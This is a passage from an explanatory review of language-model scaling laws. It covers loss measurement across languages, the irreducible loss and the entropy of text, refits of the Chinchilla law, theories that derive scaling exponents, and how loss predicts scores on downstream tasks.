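| French | 1.2 | 57.8 | 48 | 0.795 | 0.95 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61.2 | 44 | 0.602 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 75.8 | 47 | 0.564 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96.3 | 48 | 0.461 | 0.92 |
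| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 91.1 | 46 | 0.492 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 95.5 | 37 | 0.337 | 0.88 |

Loss is better measured per unit of content than per byte. Bits per byte vary almost threefold across these texts, but a model that scores 0.34 on Hindi is not three times as good as one that scores 0.96 on English. The figures adjusted for content stay between 0.84 and 0.98.

The results for data are less clear. The best number of bytes per parameter ranges from 58 to 96, so bytes fail the test, but the adjusted figures vary proportionally just as much, from 37 to 62. The dummy bytes give the clearest comparison because they change only the description of the text. With them, the optimum rose from 62 to 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only bytes mattered and doubled to 124 if only content mattered. The set-up may explain part of this result. Padding the text halved the content that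 fit in the fixed context of 8,192 bytes, and it made the byte-level layers process twice as many bytes for the same content.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained models on all six real languages together, in amounts chosen to contain equal content. The best ratio was then similar whichever language they tested, between 69 and 78 bytes per parameter. This result is useful for developers of multilingual models, but it doesn't show that the byte is a natural unit, because the researchers had already used the relative lengths to decide how much of each language to include.

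Content would be a more natural measure of data than bytes, but it is harder to quantify. Arnett and colleagues rely on translations, which exist for only some texts and don't apply to computer code. Adjusting training data for relative length slightly improved their predictions of multilingual models' performance, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Compression is another option. They found that a language that needed 4 times as many bytes as English needed only about 1.7 times as many after compression with gzip, a common program. A stronger compressor might close more of the gap. But the strongest compressors of text are language models, and if one were used to measure the data, D would depend on the kind of loss that the scaling law is supposed to predict.

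## The corpus and the irreducible loss

Even when two models share a tokenizer, their losses are comparable only on the same test text, because some text is harder to predict than other text. A loss figure combines the difficulty of the text with the shortcomings of the model. The irreducible loss E in a scaling law is an attempt to separate the two.

### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that after a certain context, a source of text continues with token *a* half of the time, *b* a quarter of the time and *c* a quarter of the time. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the entropy of the source, and no model can have a lower average loss. A second model assigns a probability of 1/4 each to *a* and *b* and 1/2 to *c*. Its average loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the model's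 divergence from the source.

In general, if p is the true probability of a token and q the model's probability,

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The left side is the cross-entropy loss. The first term on the right is the entropy, which does not depend on the model. The second is the divergence, which is zero if q equals p for every token and positive otherwise. For a whole corpus, one averages all three terms over the contexts.

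Researchers can measure only the sum. They can calculate a loss from q and the token that came next, but each term on the right requires p. A context of more than a few words rarely occurs twice, so they cannot estimate p by counting what follows it. A loss of 1.75 bits could come from the second model above or from a perfect model of a source with four continuations that have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

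A model's confidence does not show how much of its loss is irreducible. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) considers calibrated models, for which tokens given a 70 percent chance appear 70 percent of the time. The loss of a calibrated model equals the average entropy of its predictions, however much it has failed to learn. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Real models are also close to calibrated. In the paper, adjusting the probabilities of 45 released models to correct any miscalibration reduced the loss by less than 0.34 percent.

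### One model on several corpora

*One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives the losses of one 27-billion-parameter model on several kinds of text. The model's loss is 0.587 bits per byte on English, 0.205 on computer code, 0.778 on Chinese web text and 1.022 on a second Chinese collection. Character encoding may explain part of the gap between English and Chinese, but not the gap between the two Chinese collections.

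With these figures, a test set that is 90 percent English and 10 percent code by bytes gives a loss of 0.549. For the same model, an even mixture gives 0.396, which is 28 percent less. Literary text can also be harder to predict than web text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model had a clearly higher loss on poems from Project Gutenberg's books than on web pages or Wikipedia.

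Loss can differ a lot even between two samples of English web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested five models on C4, a cleaned collection of pages from 2019, and on pages from August 2026 that they had cleaned in a similar way. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.692 bits per byte on C4 and 0.570 on the newer pages, and GLM-4.5-Base scored 0.602 and 0.509. All five models had lower loss on the newer pages, although they are unlikely to have trained on them, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not claim to know why.

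Loss therefore depends on both the model and the corpus. The five models kept the same order on both samples, so the ranking of models can be more stable than their losses. The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data may be stable too. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on other datasets, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on code from GitHub. But their irreducible loss, E = 1.69, applies to one mixture, in which 45 percent of the text came from DeepMind's own web collection, 30 percent from books, and the rest from C4, news, code and Wikipedia.

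### Shannon's guessing game and Hilberg's conjecture

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". Claude Shannon tried to measure this entropy for English in 1951. He showed people part of a passage, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. Someone who thought exactly like the guesser could rebuild the passage from these numbers, so the passage contains no more information than the numbers do, which gives an upper bound on the entropy. Shannon also derived a lower bound, which assumes that people guess the letters in the best possible order. With 100 letters of context, his bounds were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

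Shannon thought the entropy per letter was close to levelling off at this length. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a steady decline. He proposed that the total entropy of a text of n letters grows only as the square root of n, so each new letter adds an amount proportional to 1/√n. If Hilberg was right, the entropy rate, meaning the entropy per letter with unlimited context, is zero.

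Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls Hilberg's evidence meager, because it stopped at 100 letters. Researchers now usually consider a relaxed version:

H(n) = hn + An^β

Here H(n) is the total entropy of n symbols and h is the entropy rate, which may be positive. According to Dębowski, estimates of β from a text-compression algorithm are about 0.8 and differ little between languages. The entropy of the next symbol then exceeds h by an amount that falls as n^−0.2, so halving the excess takes 32 times as much context. An otherwise perfect model with a limited context could therefore have a loss floor well above h.

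It is hard to tell whether h is zero. Measuring how much information the first half of a text carries about the second half doesn't help. This quantity is the entropy of the first half plus that of the second, minus that of the whole, and *L²M* (2025) points out that a linear term cancels out, because hn/2 + hn/2 − hn = 0. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that Hilberg's original conjecture is now considered too strong, while Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, describes the question as open. Tanaka-Ishii studied how a related measure of entropy grows with length in novels, but left out the linear term because the available lengths were too short to separate it reliably from the slower-growing part.

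Language models allow a much longer version of Shannon's experiment, since they give a probability for every possible continuation. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web text and measured how the loss per character depended on the amount of context. At 100 characters, the loss was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss on poems, however, seemed to level off.

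The decline probably comes from the text rather than the models. Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters directly in the web text and found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. The decline may occur because a reader keeps learning about a text's subject and style as it goes on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which the slow decline comes from uncertainty about the text's grammar.

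In the appendix to their 2022 scaling-law paper, Hoffmann and colleagues define the ideal predictor for sequences up to a maximum length. So at best, E is the entropy of the next token given a limited context, and raising that limit could lower E.

### Two fits to the same runs

E is also uncertain for statistical reasons. The research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from a published graph and refitted the joint law. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports the result:

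L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The runs had not changed, but E rose from 1.69 to 1.82. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the errors so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Their paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the constants give:

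| | 2022, as printed | 2022, before rounding | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss (from unrounded terms) | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The refit raises the predicted loss by 2 percent compared with the printed constants, but it cuts the reducible loss by 36 percent. The two versions differ almost entirely in how they divide the loss between E and the data term. This division is hard to determine from a fit because a slow decline towards a low floor looks much like a faster decline towards a higher one. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, well within the range of the runs, the unrounded constants of 2022 predict a loss of 2.531 nats and the refit predicts 2.530, although their values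 of E differ by 0.124.

The refit is more trustworthy than the original. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods did, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03 nats, which is less than 2 percent of E but about a fifth of the reducible loss in the table. That standard error is also calculated on the assumption that the law has the correct form.

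### Estimates from current models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E from larger and newer models. They were studying ensembles, groups of models whose predictions one combines, and needed to know how much of the loss any model could still remove. They fitted 28 ensembles from five model families, giving each family its own exponents but requiring all of them to share one E. To find a plausible range, they fixed E at many different values, refitted the family-specific terms for reducible loss, and kept the values that fitted nearly as well as the best one. In bits per byte, they found:

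| Text | Best estimate of E | Range | Lowest loss of a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages of August 2026 | 0.458 | 0.375 to 0.481 | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |
| C4 | 0.555 | 0.461 to 0.602 | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) |

The top of each range is the lowest loss that a model has achieved, since the entropy can't be higher than that. Curve-fitting alone would extend the range for the newer pages to 0.508, which is higher than the loss a released model has already achieved.

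If the best estimate of the irreducible loss is correct, only 5 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the newer pages is reducible. If the irreducible loss is at the bottom of the estimated range, 22 percent is reducible. The model's loss is also below Shannon's lower bound, but the conditions differed from his, since the models had up to 1,024 tokens of context and the text included punctuation and capital letters.

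Context also affects how models compare. In separate tests with only 512 bytes of context, Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base 0.682. On the newer web pages with the longer context, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead, with 0.481 against 0.491. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an E of 0.593 for the 512-byte tests, well above their estimate for the newer pages.

### How E changes the exponent

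An error in E affects the exponents too. If the reducible loss falls as N^−α, the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is −α times the reducible share of the loss. When half the loss is reducible, a straight line fitted to the whole loss therefore gives about half the true exponent.

Barkeshli and colleagues found an error of this size in published data. They fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without the constant. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times as large. They expect the same problem in an earlier estimate of 0.07 that also omitted the constant.

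Including a constant helps only if its value is about right. Marin, an open research project, trained a family of models called Delphi. On the newer web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured average losses of 0.960 bits per byte for Delphi models with 447 million parameters and 0.644 for those with 9.7 billion. The exponent that connects these two points depends on E:

| Assumed E, in bits per byte | Exponent | Growth in size that halves the reducible loss |
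|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 210-fold |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 16-fold |
| 0.458 | 0.32 | 9-fold |
| 0.481 | 0.35 | 7-fold |

(The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so these exponents combine the effects of size and data.)

Anyone who wants to explain an exponent's value needs to know E first. Dębowski, for instance, compares exponents predicted from text statistics with those that Kaplan and colleagues measured without including E, and that omission could explain part of the mismatch.

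### A property of text or a fitting constant

E could be a property of the text, its entropy. It could also be a fitting constant that absorbs whatever the other terms don't capture, including the effects of context length, model family and data cleaning.

Barkeshli and colleagues support the second reading by arguing that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true generative model assigns probabilities to texts. Drawing documents at random from the corpus would define probabilities, but the resulting entropy would be far below any estimate of E. C4 has about 365 million documents, so 29 bits are enough to identify one of them, which comes to 0.007 bits per byte for a page of 4,000 bytes. A sensible answer requires imagining a larger population of pages that people might have written, and it is unclear which pages belong to it.

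Their experiments also show how much E depends on the set-up. Using two-layer transformers and contexts of 50 to 100 tokens, they obtained values of 3.18 and 2.80 nats per token for natural language. Their tokenizer and corpus differ from Hoffmann and colleagues', but the short contexts and shallow networks probably explain much of the gap between these values and 1.69. A two-layer network might not become an ideal predictor even with unlimited width. Training length may matter too, because Scheibner and colleagues found that a model learns to use distant context much more slowly than nearby context.

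Some of this is compatible with the first reading. Water's boiling point varies with pressure, but the boiling point at a stated pressure is still a property of water. Similarly, the entropy of a certain kind of text given 1,000 tokens of context could be a real magnitude, even if the "entropy of English" is not.

Experiments could distinguish between the readings. If E is a property of the text, separate fits to different model families should give the same E when the text and context length are the same. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fit does not test this, because it assumes a shared E. Repeating the separate fits at longer and longer contexts would show whether this value levels off or keeps falling, as Hilberg's conjecture implies.

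Researchers could also use text whose entropy they know. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on text from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it. One can calculate the entropy of such a model exactly and compare it with the fitted E, which was 5.40 nats per token in their experiment. With natural text, one could insert a random byte after every 100 bytes. Each random byte adds 8 bits of entropy, so an E of 0.458 bits per byte should rise to (45.8 + 8)/101, or 0.533. If it rose by a different amount, E would reflect something other than the text's unpredictability.

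A fitted E also cannot be the entropy if a model with the same context length has a lower average loss on a large sample of unseen text from the same corpus. The text must be unseen because a model that has memorized a passage can predict it almost perfectly. Outsiders cannot run this test on the best-known estimate, 1.69, because DeepMind did not release the corpus behind it.

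## What theories of scaling put in place of the counted quantities

The best argument that parameters, tokens and loss are more than convenient measures comes from theories that derive power laws from assumptions about data and learning. If such a derivation requires a quantity, that quantity has a theoretical role, unlike kilowatt-hours. Most of the derivations require the loss and the amount of data. The parameter count usually enters through an extra assumption, and compute enters only as a budget.

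### The simplest derivation

Suppose that predicting text depends on many separate features of the data, ranked by importance, and that missing the k-th feature costs an error of k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the n most important features makes errors only on the rest, so the error left is

sum over k > n of k^−(1+α) ≈ n^−α / α

With α = 1 and n = 100, the missing terms 1/101², 1/102² and so on add up to 0.00995, and the formula gives 0.01. Learning ten times as many features reduces the error to 10 percent of its earlier value if α is 1, but only to 46 percent if α is 0.34.

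In linear regression and related methods, the features are independent directions in which the data vary, and theorists call the list of their strengths a spectrum. A power-law spectrum produces a power law in the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that most of these results concern squared error in linear models, which are very different from transformers that predict the next token.

The n in this derivation is the number of learned features, not weights. Relating it to the parameter count N requires an assumption about how many weights each feature takes. If every feature takes c weights, then n = N/c, the exponent stays at α, and c affects only the coefficient. But if rarer features take more weights, in proportion to k^δ, then n features take about n^(1+δ) weights, and the exponent for N drops to α/(1+δ). The fitted exponent therefore depends on both the data and how the number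 of weights per feature grows with rarity.

The same assumption would give effective parameters a physical meaning. If rounding the weights means every feature needs 1.4 times as many weights, the model behaves as if its parameter count N were divided by 1.4, whatever its size and training data. Some of the multipliers fitted to low-precision models change with the amount of data, which is inconsistent with this explanation.

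### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the derivation to quanta, which are skills or pieces of knowledge, such as how to continue a numbered list. It assumes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that the model learns the most useful quanta first, and that the k-th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). If all quanta take the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α.

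Their argument for data also assumes that a model learns a skill once it has seen some fixed number of examples of it. A dataset of size D contains about D × k^−(1+α) examples of the k-th skill. The rarest skill learned then has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent for data therefore follows from the exponent for model size, so the theory is easy to check. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a model-size exponent of 0.34, from which the theory predicts 0.25 for data, fairly close to their 0.28. The model-size exponent from the 2024 refit gives a prediction of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37.

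*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of error more generally. The quanta model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts that the two exponents are equal, and this prediction agrees better with published results.

Michaud and colleagues first tested their mechanism on artificial data with 500 subtasks of known frequency. Each subtask asked whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

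The evidence from language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly each would change the model's weights in training. Group size fell with rank k as k^−1.24. The losses of larger models in the same family implied k^−1.08, or about k^−1.16 after allowing for the irreducible loss, which Michaud and colleagues left out. But they put the uncertainty in the 1.24 at 0.2 or more, so α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both the 0.076 reported in 2020 and the 0.34 reported in 2022.

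Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on most individual tokens improves gradually, across several model sizes. All-or-nothing skills can explain this only if most tokens depend on many such skills. They concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

### Data manifolds and percolation

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from geometry instead. Data with thousands of coordinates may vary in only a few independent ways, in which case they lie near a surface, or manifold, of low dimension d. If a network cuts this surface into N regions and fits a linear function in each, the width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The gap between a smooth function and its linear approximation grows as the square of the width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

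An exponent of 0.34 would need a manifold of about 12 dimensions, and 0.076 would need about 53. To check the formula, Sharma and Kaplan generated data with random "teacher" networks whose properties they could adjust, then measured the dimension separately from the exponent. They also tested the formula on image classifiers and language models. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that it applies to text, because sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

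Neither account explains where its central assumption comes from. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive both assumptions from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points of a grid are linked at random. In Brill's model, each point is a possible input, and two neighbouring inputs are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both. With few links, the grid contains many separate clusters, which act like quanta. Above a critical density of links, one cluster spreads across the whole grid, and the task becomes fitting a single function on a manifold.

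At the critical density, in six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^−2. This standard result of percolation theory gives α = 1, so the value need not be assumed. The predicted exponents for an ideal learner are then 1/2 for data and, if the learner fits each cluster's function quickly enough, 1 for model size.

Model size in this theory means effective degrees of freedom, and Brill leaves open how to convert these into parameters. A network with one very narrow layer, for example, has limited capacity no matter how many parameters its other layers have. If degrees of freedom equal parameters, the predicted exponent is 1, nearly three times the refitted value of 0.35. If they grow with the width of the network, which in Hoffmann and colleagues' models is roughly proportional to N^0.387, the predicted exponent is 0.387. The prediction is therefore either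 far off or nearly right, depending on a conversion that nobody has established. The predicted data exponent of 1/2 needs no such conversion. It is higher than the fitted 0.37, which Brill takes as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently from data.

### An exponent predicted from two statistics of language

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a text, with no free parameters. Their theory applies when the model is large enough and trained well enough for data to be the only limit.

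The first property is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For every pair of tokens, one counts how often the second appears n positions after the first and subtracts the count expected by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the data exponent of the 2022 law.) The second property is how much context helps predict the next token. As n grows, the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens falls towards a limit, and the gap to that limit shrinks roughly as n^−γ.

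The derivation takes three steps:

1. Random error in counts from D training tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^−β is larger than this, so the model can use context up to a horizon proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
2. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the horizon, its loss is close to the entropy of the next token given that much context.
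3. Putting the horizon into n^−γ gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

The tests used TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

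On TinyStories, doubling the usable context therefore takes about 3.4 times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction within the error margins no matter how many of the eight data points they included in the fit. On TinyStories, it agreed when they fitted up to ten of the first twelve points.

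They also looked at the loss for each context length separately. These curves differ widely, but dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^−γ made them nearly coincide. This is a more demanding test than matching a single slope, because the same two exponents have to work for a whole family of curves.

Measuring γ does involve trained models, but it uses how loss changes with context length at a fixed amount of data, not how loss changes with the amount of data, which is what the theory predicts. Different kinds of transformer gave similar values of γ, as did another type of network and a method that looks up matching passages.

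Tests of the theory have so far been small, with horizons of only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. If the theory is right, the data exponent should change once there is enough data to push the horizon past that point. Rescaling the loss by n^−γ also treats the entropy as a power law, which works only if its limit is small. Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted a limit of 1.69 nats, which may partly explain why their data exponent is much higher than 0.14 or 0.185.

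Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress, but write that no framework can yet predict exponents robustly across realistic settings.

### Power laws from random walks

The quanta and spectrum accounts and Cagnetta and colleagues all trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They placed about 50,000 links at random between 8,192 nodes and treated each node as a token. Each "text" was a walk that moved to a random neighbour at every step. In these texts, all tokens are about equally common, and correlations fade exponentially.

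Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still produced power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for model size and 24 times for data.

This shows that a power law in the loss is poor evidence for any one mechanism. It doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues, though. The next step of a random walk depends only on the current node, so a longer horizon doesn't help, and all the improvement comes from better estimates within the horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this kind of improvement is negligible for language.

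How loss scales also depends on the learner. Counting transitions would give a reducible loss that falls as 1/D, faster than the transformers' loss fell. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that using the best training algorithm for each model size might eliminate the power law in N, because small models often fail to learn a solution they could represent.

Still, the data affect the exponents. The exponent for model size was 0.98 for text generated from the frequencies of token pairs in English, and 0.50 for real English. The exponent for data changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41. The quanta formula, applied to the exponents for model size, would predict 0.49 and 0.33 for data, which are again too low.

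### Curves that coincide

When measurements from very different systems fall on one curve after rescaling, physicists often conclude that they have the right variables. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found this pattern in the loss curves of transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on images or on records of chess games. They gave each model the best amount of data for its size, subtracted the irreducible loss, and divided the remaining loss and the training time by their final values. The curves for all sizes then nearly coincided.

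The joint law explains why. When compute is divided optimally, the penalty for limited data is a fixed multiple r of the penalty for limited model size, where r is the exponent for model size divided by the exponent for data. A fraction x of the way through training, the reducible loss divided by its final value is

(r × x^−β + 1) / (r + 1)

with β now the data exponent of the joint law again. Model size has cancelled out. With the 2022 exponents, any such model would have a reducible loss 50 percent above its final value a tenth of the way through training and 12 percent above it at the halfway point. This assumes a constant learning rate. Other schedules bend the curve, but in nearly the same way for every size.

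When the learning rate fell to zero at the end of training, the differences between model sizes became smaller than the differences between repeated runs of one model. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to the rescaling, since dividing each run's loss by its final value cancels much of that run's random variation.

The curves separated when Qiu and colleagues subtracted a constant far from the fitted irreducible loss, which suggests that reducible loss is a better variable than total loss. The result is much less informative about N, because these transformers differed only in width, and labeling them by width instead of parameter count would give the same curves.

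### Loss, size and data as macroscopic quantities

Loss, like the pressure of a gas, is an aggregate over many small parts. Simon and colleagues extend this comparison to how the laws are derived. Physicists derive the ideal gas law by letting the number of molecules grow without limit. A similar derivation for neural networks would probably have to let model size N and the amount of data grow together, because an infinitely large model with a fixed dataset has no scaling law in N. Qiu and colleagues see their matching curves as evidence that such a joint limit exists.

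Scaling laws resemble the laws of critical phenomena in physics more closely than they resemble Boyle's law. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of any dilute gas is inversely proportional to its volume, whereas the exponents of scaling laws change with the data. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, materials fall into universality classes whose members share exponents but differ in their coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may belong to one class, so that the text fixes the exponent and the architecture changes only the coefficient. Gundlach and colleagues found a lower compute exponent for their LSTMs than for their transformers, so LSTMs may belong to a different class. The two could still share the data exponent if only their exponents for model size differ.

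### Which quantities the derivations need

Loss appears in all of these theories, nearly always as the reducible part. Data also keeps a clear role as the number of chances to observe a pattern, but the theories separate the amount of distinct text from the number of training steps, which D combines when a model reads each text once. In Cagnetta and colleagues' account, the limit is sampling error, which rereading a text doesn't reduce. Michaud and colleagues also consider a version in which the limit is the number of training steps, so a second pass could help. This may be why repeated text helps, but less than new text.

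The parameter count fares worse, because the theories count skills, regions or degrees of freedom instead, and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory has no variable for model size. Nobody has derived the way N and D combine in the joint law either. When Barkeshli and colleagues let the data exponent differ for each model size in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the squared error fell to about a sixth of its previous value. A more flexible fit was bound to reduce the error, but the variation in the exponent suggests that the effects of model size and data may not simply add.

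All of these theories derive the loss without using compute. Compute enters only when minimizing the loss at a fixed budget of 6ND, and its exponent follows from those for N and D. In the quanta model, the compute exponent is α/(α + 2), or 1/3 at Brill's value of α = 1. If a new algorithm halved the operations needed to train the same network, the curve of loss against compute would shift, but the model would learn the same features from the same text.

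Looped models are the best reason to think that computation matters in its own right, because their extra passes lower the loss without adding parameters or data. A theory that covered them would need a variable for the computation spent on each token. Total compute, C, is that variable multiplied by the number of tokens.

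## How well loss predicts performance on tasks

Theories of scaling derive a model's loss, but the people who pay for a training run usually want to know what the model will be able to do. They tend to forecast this in two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss of the planned model. A curve fitted to existing models then converts that loss into a score on a downstream task, such as a set of exam questions. The curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing and level off near a maximum. A common choice is the logistic formula

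accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, a + b is the maximum, L₀ is the loss halfway up the curve and k sets the steepness.

An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and its effect depends on the position on the curve. For example, on a test with four options per question, with b = 0.25, a = 0.65, k = 10 and L₀ = 2, a model with a loss of 2.00 scores 57.5 percent. If the scaling law predicted a loss of 2.04, the forecast would be 51.1 percent, so a 2 percent error in the loss would become a 6-point error in the score. (The 2022 law was off by about 2 percent on the largest runs when Bryant and Liu held them back.) At a loss of 2.30, near the bottom of the curve, the same error of 0.04 moves the forecast by only 1 point. But small models are often near the bottom, where the curve is almost flat, so it is hard to estimate the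 curve's steepness or maximum from their scores.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) reports that this method had an average error of 3.8 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and 4.2 points for one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Predicting accuracy from N and D without first predicting loss gave average errors of more than 30 points. On two sets of school science questions, the first step overestimated the loss, and the second step then underestimated the accuracy. These forecasts used the loss on the correct answers to the task, though loss on ordinary web text also predicted accuracy well for several tasks.

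The second step assumes that one curve fits all the models, so that equal loss means equal scores. This is the test of sufficiency again, applied to test scores. The assumption could easily fail, because loss is an average over a whole corpus. Two models could have the same average even if one is better at predicting recipes and the other is better at predicting algebra.

### Evidence that loss is enough

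In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the assumption on models that shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested each model about every 43 billion tokens on twelve tasks, from trivia to school mathematics. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored alike if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training, gave the same result.

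The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.80 to −0.996, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because loss and scores both improve during most training runs. The agreement between models of different sizes is much better evidence that loss predicts performance.

On four of the tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to rise. These tasks were two broad exams, including the English-language MMLU, and two versions of a school mathematics test. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Other researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, but on the two exams Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability of the right answer. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their corpus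 and tokenizer, so other developers cannot use it as a warning level.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the architecture, tokenizer and data as well. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some came from Llama transformers and some from Mamba, a type of network that carries a running memory instead of using attention. For each set-up they fitted a curve relating loss on ordinary text to loss on the correct answers of a task:

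L_task = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

They then changed one feature, trained new models, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference, and architecture and tokenizer usually made little. The training data made a large difference. Two of their Mamba models, with 421 million parameters each, had nearly equal losses on a collection of educational web pages but very different losses on tasks:

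| Loss on | Model trained on C4 web pages | Model trained on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Endings of everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 2.94 | 3.23 |
| Practical physical problems (PIQA) | 3.73 | 4.14 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 5.04 | 4.51 |

The Pile includes academic text and computer code, which may explain its advantage on exam questions. Changing the architecture had a small effect by comparison. When Mamba and Llama models of about this size trained on the same data, their average task losses differed by 0.02 or 0.03 for two datasets and by 0.16 for the third.

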